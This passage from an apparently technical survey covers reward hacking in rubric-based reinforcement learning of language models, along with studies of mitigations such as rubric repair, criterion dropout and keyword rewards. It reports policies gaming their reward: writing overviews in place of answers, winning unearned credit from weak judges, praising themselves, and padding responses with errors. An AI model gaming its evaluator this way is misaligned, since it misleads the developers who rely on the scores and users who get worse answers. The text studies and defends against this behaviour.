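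Early on, some policies also learned to hack the checklist reward by writing an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. Viswanathan and colleagues then added one maximum-weight criterion to every checklist, which required the response to address the request directly and leave out unnecessary material.

### Credit that the policy has not earned

A policy can gain rubric reward when the judge marks a criterion as met even though it isn't. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often this happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping everything else the same.

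A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same responses against the same rubrics, but its grades never affected training. On the starting model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, and most of its errors were giving credit where the panel did not.

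Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the policy had just begun to receive credit, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

If the policy gains credit for criteria worth 100 points and all three panel members reject criteria worth 65 of those points, the rate is 65%. This measure is conservative because a criterion isn't counted if even one panel member accepts it.

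| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak-judge medical run, about two thirds of the new credit was undeserved. That share would also rise if genuine improvements became rarer, but the policy's score on an outside test, HealthBench, also fell after step 200. It rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by that step, then dropped to 0.277 by step 450. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.316 by step 450. Exploitation of the weak judge rose similarly in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so a more capable policy did not solve the problem.

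Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases of unearned credit by cause. In 36%, the judge gave credit when the response met only part of a criterion, such as giving two examples where the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something that the response only implied or left out, such as the reason for a recommendation. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea, or a mention of the general topic, in place of the specific claim. The strong judge gave about a seventh as much unearned credit, but the three causes occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones might therefore help with either judge, although the study did not test this.

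Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to trace a policy's behaviour to any one of them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by adding a known bias. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever the response had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight settings, the total reward kept rising while the judge's score stalled or fell. When the feature was self-praise, training on medical prompts lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without the added bias raised it to 47.4.

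The policies began exploiting some biases much later than others. On instruction-following prompts, exploitation began around step 116 for certain favoured words, step 301 for a particular format and step 478 for self-praise. It began sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to appear in good responses. Several hundred steps without visible exploitation are therefore little assurance that a judge is safe to keep training against.

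### Knowing when to stop

As with a learned reward model, the training score can keep rising after quality peaks, and grading every checkpoint with three frontier models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that uses only the policy. They put the rubric in the prompt, have the policy write ten responses, and then calculate how likely the same responses would be without the rubric:

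gap = average per token of [log π(response | prompt) − log π(response | prompt and rubric)]

The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write as though it had seen the rubric. Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the reward's peak.

In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical model's responses an average reward of 0.75 when the rubric was in its prompt. Under the weak judge, the trained policy never got above 0.38 without the rubric. The model could already meet most of the criteria when it was shown them, and training taught it only part of what to include when it wasn't.

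### A correct judge with an incomplete rubric

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward worse answers, as the long painkiller answer shows. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's responses to 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The same three panel models judged each pair with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

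The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7, without using the rubric:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had lengthened the responses from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. The strong judge limited the drop in the overall rating, which in medicine was about twice as large with the weak judge.

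The likely cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "include this" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid this" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This imbalance is hard to avoid because it is easier to list the facts that belong in an answer than all the ways to get it wrong.

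When Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints on the same prompt, those that met more "include this" criteria tended to write longer responses (a correlation of 0.53), make more factual claims (0.44) and make more false ones (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01). This suggests that the longer responses contained more errors mainly because they made more claims.

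These correlations do not establish causation. Mahmoud and colleagues say that a proper test would change the weights or add criteria about specific errors, then train again. They trained only once in each configuration, so they cannot say how much the results would vary with another random seed. The reference judges are also models and may make some of the same mistakes as the training judges. Medical and science experts agreed reasonably well with the panel's verdicts on individual criteria, but no human compared the complete responses.

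The 78.4% figure also depends on the instructions to the judges, who were told to rate conciseness and relevance and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that is fully accurate. Many patients would agree with that ranking, but the instruction favours the starting model's shorter responses. On HealthBench, the same training run raised the score by almost half. Physicians wrote the HealthBench rubrics, but 76.1% of their weight also rewards including something, so the benchmark may overrate long answers in the same way. The lower rating for factual correctness is the most worrying result, because correctness depends less on the judges' taste than the other qualities they rated.

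### Repairing a rubric before training

One approach is to look for the gaps in advance. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France whose rubric checks only whether the answer is Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

Their method has a language model write a bad response that meets every criterion in the rubric. If a separate judge confirms that the response has a serious flaw, another model revises the rubric so that the response loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the revision keeps the other valid criteria. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row produce no accepted change.

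The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best alternative method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The repair added hardly any criteria, so most of the improvement came from making the existing ones more exact. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible weaknesses instead of writing an actual bad response.

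Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 prompts. Their rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure, but the size of the benefit varied. The weakest policy's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 15.6 to 24.3. The strongest policy's score rose from 40.0 to 42.4, and rubrics written in one go had already raised it to 41.7. Yang and colleagues did not track a second judge's scores during training, so it is unclear whether repaired rubrics delay the decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found. The method also depends on the attacking model generating the flaws that a policy would find, and on the judge detecting them.

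### Changing the criteria during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as the policy improves. If every response in a GRPO group meets a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every score, and subtracting the group's average removes that amount. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces only these criteria during training. A language model compares the current responses and writes up to three new criteria about their remaining differences, and the judge then rescores them.

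They tested this on scripts for short videos. In one case, all eight scripts contained every element the user had asked for, so the criterion about those elements no longer distinguished between the scripts. The replacement criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, and another dropped to zero because it called a ghost "a fear of failure" and left the supernatural events unexplained.

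The final scripts received scores out of 100 on twelve measures that stayed fixed throughout:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 72.0 |
| Replacement criteria that reward good qualities | 74.0 |
| Replacement criteria that target flaws | 75.8 |

Criteria about flaws worked best for Tian and colleagues, although they had made no difference for Gunjal and colleagues. A plausible reason is that Tian and colleagues' criteria described flaws visible in the policy's current responses, whereas Gunjal and colleagues' criteria were guesses made before training.

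GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so its own preferences could have inflated the gain. A blind comparison offers some protection against this bias, as five doctoral students preferred the scripts from flaw-targeting criteria in 38 of 60 pairs and those from the fixed rubric in 13. Two earlier methods that also change the criteria scored below fixed rubrics in the same setting, so changing the criteria is not enough by itself. On two other writing benchmarks, Tian and colleagues found only small gains, such as 8.34 against 8.26 out of 10.

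### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) keeps the rubric as written but leaves out a random 30 to 50% of its criteria at each step, with at least three always remaining. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

Dropping criteria at random is meant to stop a trick aimed at one criterion from reliably raising the reward. Suppose one response leads by 10 points because of a single criterion, and another leads by 10 points because of ten criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both responses lead by 5 points on average. But the first response's lead is always either 0 or 10, while the second's is usually between 3 and 7. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it explains their results.

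GPT-4o-mini scored the policies' answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored them to check progress. With no criteria dropped, Sonnet's score for an 8-billion-parameter policy on the research questions in ResearchQA fell by more than 21 points from its peak while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. With half of the criteria dropped, Sonnet's score fell by 16 points. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropout raised Sonnet's score from 50.4% to 57.4%. On the hardest HealthBench conversations, the largest gain for any policy was 3 points.

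Scores peaked at almost the same level during training with and without dropout. On ResearchQA, stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given 67.5%, far above the later average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when a developer cannot tell where the peak is. Unlike dropout, giving more weight to the criteria that best separate the responses lowered the late score relative to the unchanged rubric, possibly because the policy is learning to exploit those criteria.

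Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each drops out independently half the time, all three are absent in only one step in eight. Dropping them together removes the requirement in half the steps, and this version did better at every model size.

Dropout cannot add a missing criterion, and it sometimes removes a valuable one. With the four criteria in the painkiller rubric, it would leave out one at a time. The short, accurate answer would win in three of the four cases, and the long answer would win when the criterion about false claims was left out.

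### Code checks and rules from reference answers

A program can check some requirements more reliably than a language model judge, such as whether a goldfish poem has exactly eight lines. Viswanathan and colleagues had a model write such a program whenever it was confident that code could settle a checklist item, then averaged the program's result with the judge's score. A response that fails the program's check but gets 80 from the judge receives 40, so the policy can still gain reward from the judge's mistake.

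A developer can also prepare a full specification from the prompt alone, before training. It consists of a rubric, programs that check the strict requirements, and a separate overall rating for qualities that neither covers. The same specification then scores every response the policy writes, without human comparisons or reference answers. In experiments, this design ranked responses better and worked as a reward on several open-ended benchmarks, and each of the three parts contributed. The overall rating can catch a false claim that the rubric omits, but it reintroduces a score with no written reasons.

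Jiang and colleagues remove the judge from training altogether. For each prompt, a language model reads reference answers and picks out key points, with a few keywords for each. It also writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting. During training, the content score for a key point is

length of the longest keyword sequence shared in the same order / length of the longer keyword list

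The reward is the average of the content and style scores. Suppose the reference mentions a central bank, interest rates and prices, in that order. A response that mentions prices first and then the other two shares a sequence of two keywords with the reference, so its content score is 0.67. A response that includes every keyword twice has a list of six, so its content score is at most 0.50. ROUGE-L, which made answers worse in the experiment by Li and colleagues, is similar but counts every word. Keywords make up only about 15% of a reference answer, so the policy has much more freedom in how it phrases the rest.

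This reward gave the best average on the five open-ended benchmarks, with 31.1 for the 3-billion-parameter policy and 39.8 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Both scores are more than 2 points above those obtained with the reward model and the rubric judge. Ordinary fine-tuning on ten times as many reference answers came closer, at 30.5 and 38.5. The reward adds only 0.71% to the computation needed for training with random scores.

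A statement can contain the right keywords and still be false. "Raising interest rates does not lower inflation" has the same keywords, in the same order, as the sentence without "not". The method also needs a reference answer whose content other good answers should share. It therefore suits an explanation of inflation much better than a poem, since two good comic poems about a goldfish may have no important words in common.

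The studies of these methods used different policies, prompts and judges, so their gains cannot be ranked. Repairing the rubric and targeting observed flaws address missing criteria most directly. Dropout and code checks make the existing criteria harder to exploit.

### One number at the end

Training adds up the scores on the criteria before it compares responses, regardless of how the criteria were produced. Under the original painkiller rubric, an answer that gives only the correct dose earns 5 points. So does an answer that lists the side effects and recommends seeing a doctor but gets the dose wrong. Both receive a reward of 0.50 and the same advantage, although the wrong dose could hurt somebody.

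A developer can also use some of the information in the judge's verdicts that this total leaves out. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to build small web applications. When an application failed a criterion, a language model identified the code that was probably responsible. If the application had scored below its group's average, the tokens in that code counted three times as much in the update. If it had scored above average, those tokens kept their normal weight and the rest of the code counted slightly more. The pass rate on one benchmark rose from 26.9% to 41.3% during this stage of training. But a single score still determined which applications were above average, and therefore which ones the update made more likely.

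Because a doctor can read the rubric, they can object before training starts that a wrong dose loses no more points than leaving out the side effects and the referral. The doctor then has to say how many points the correct dose should be worth.
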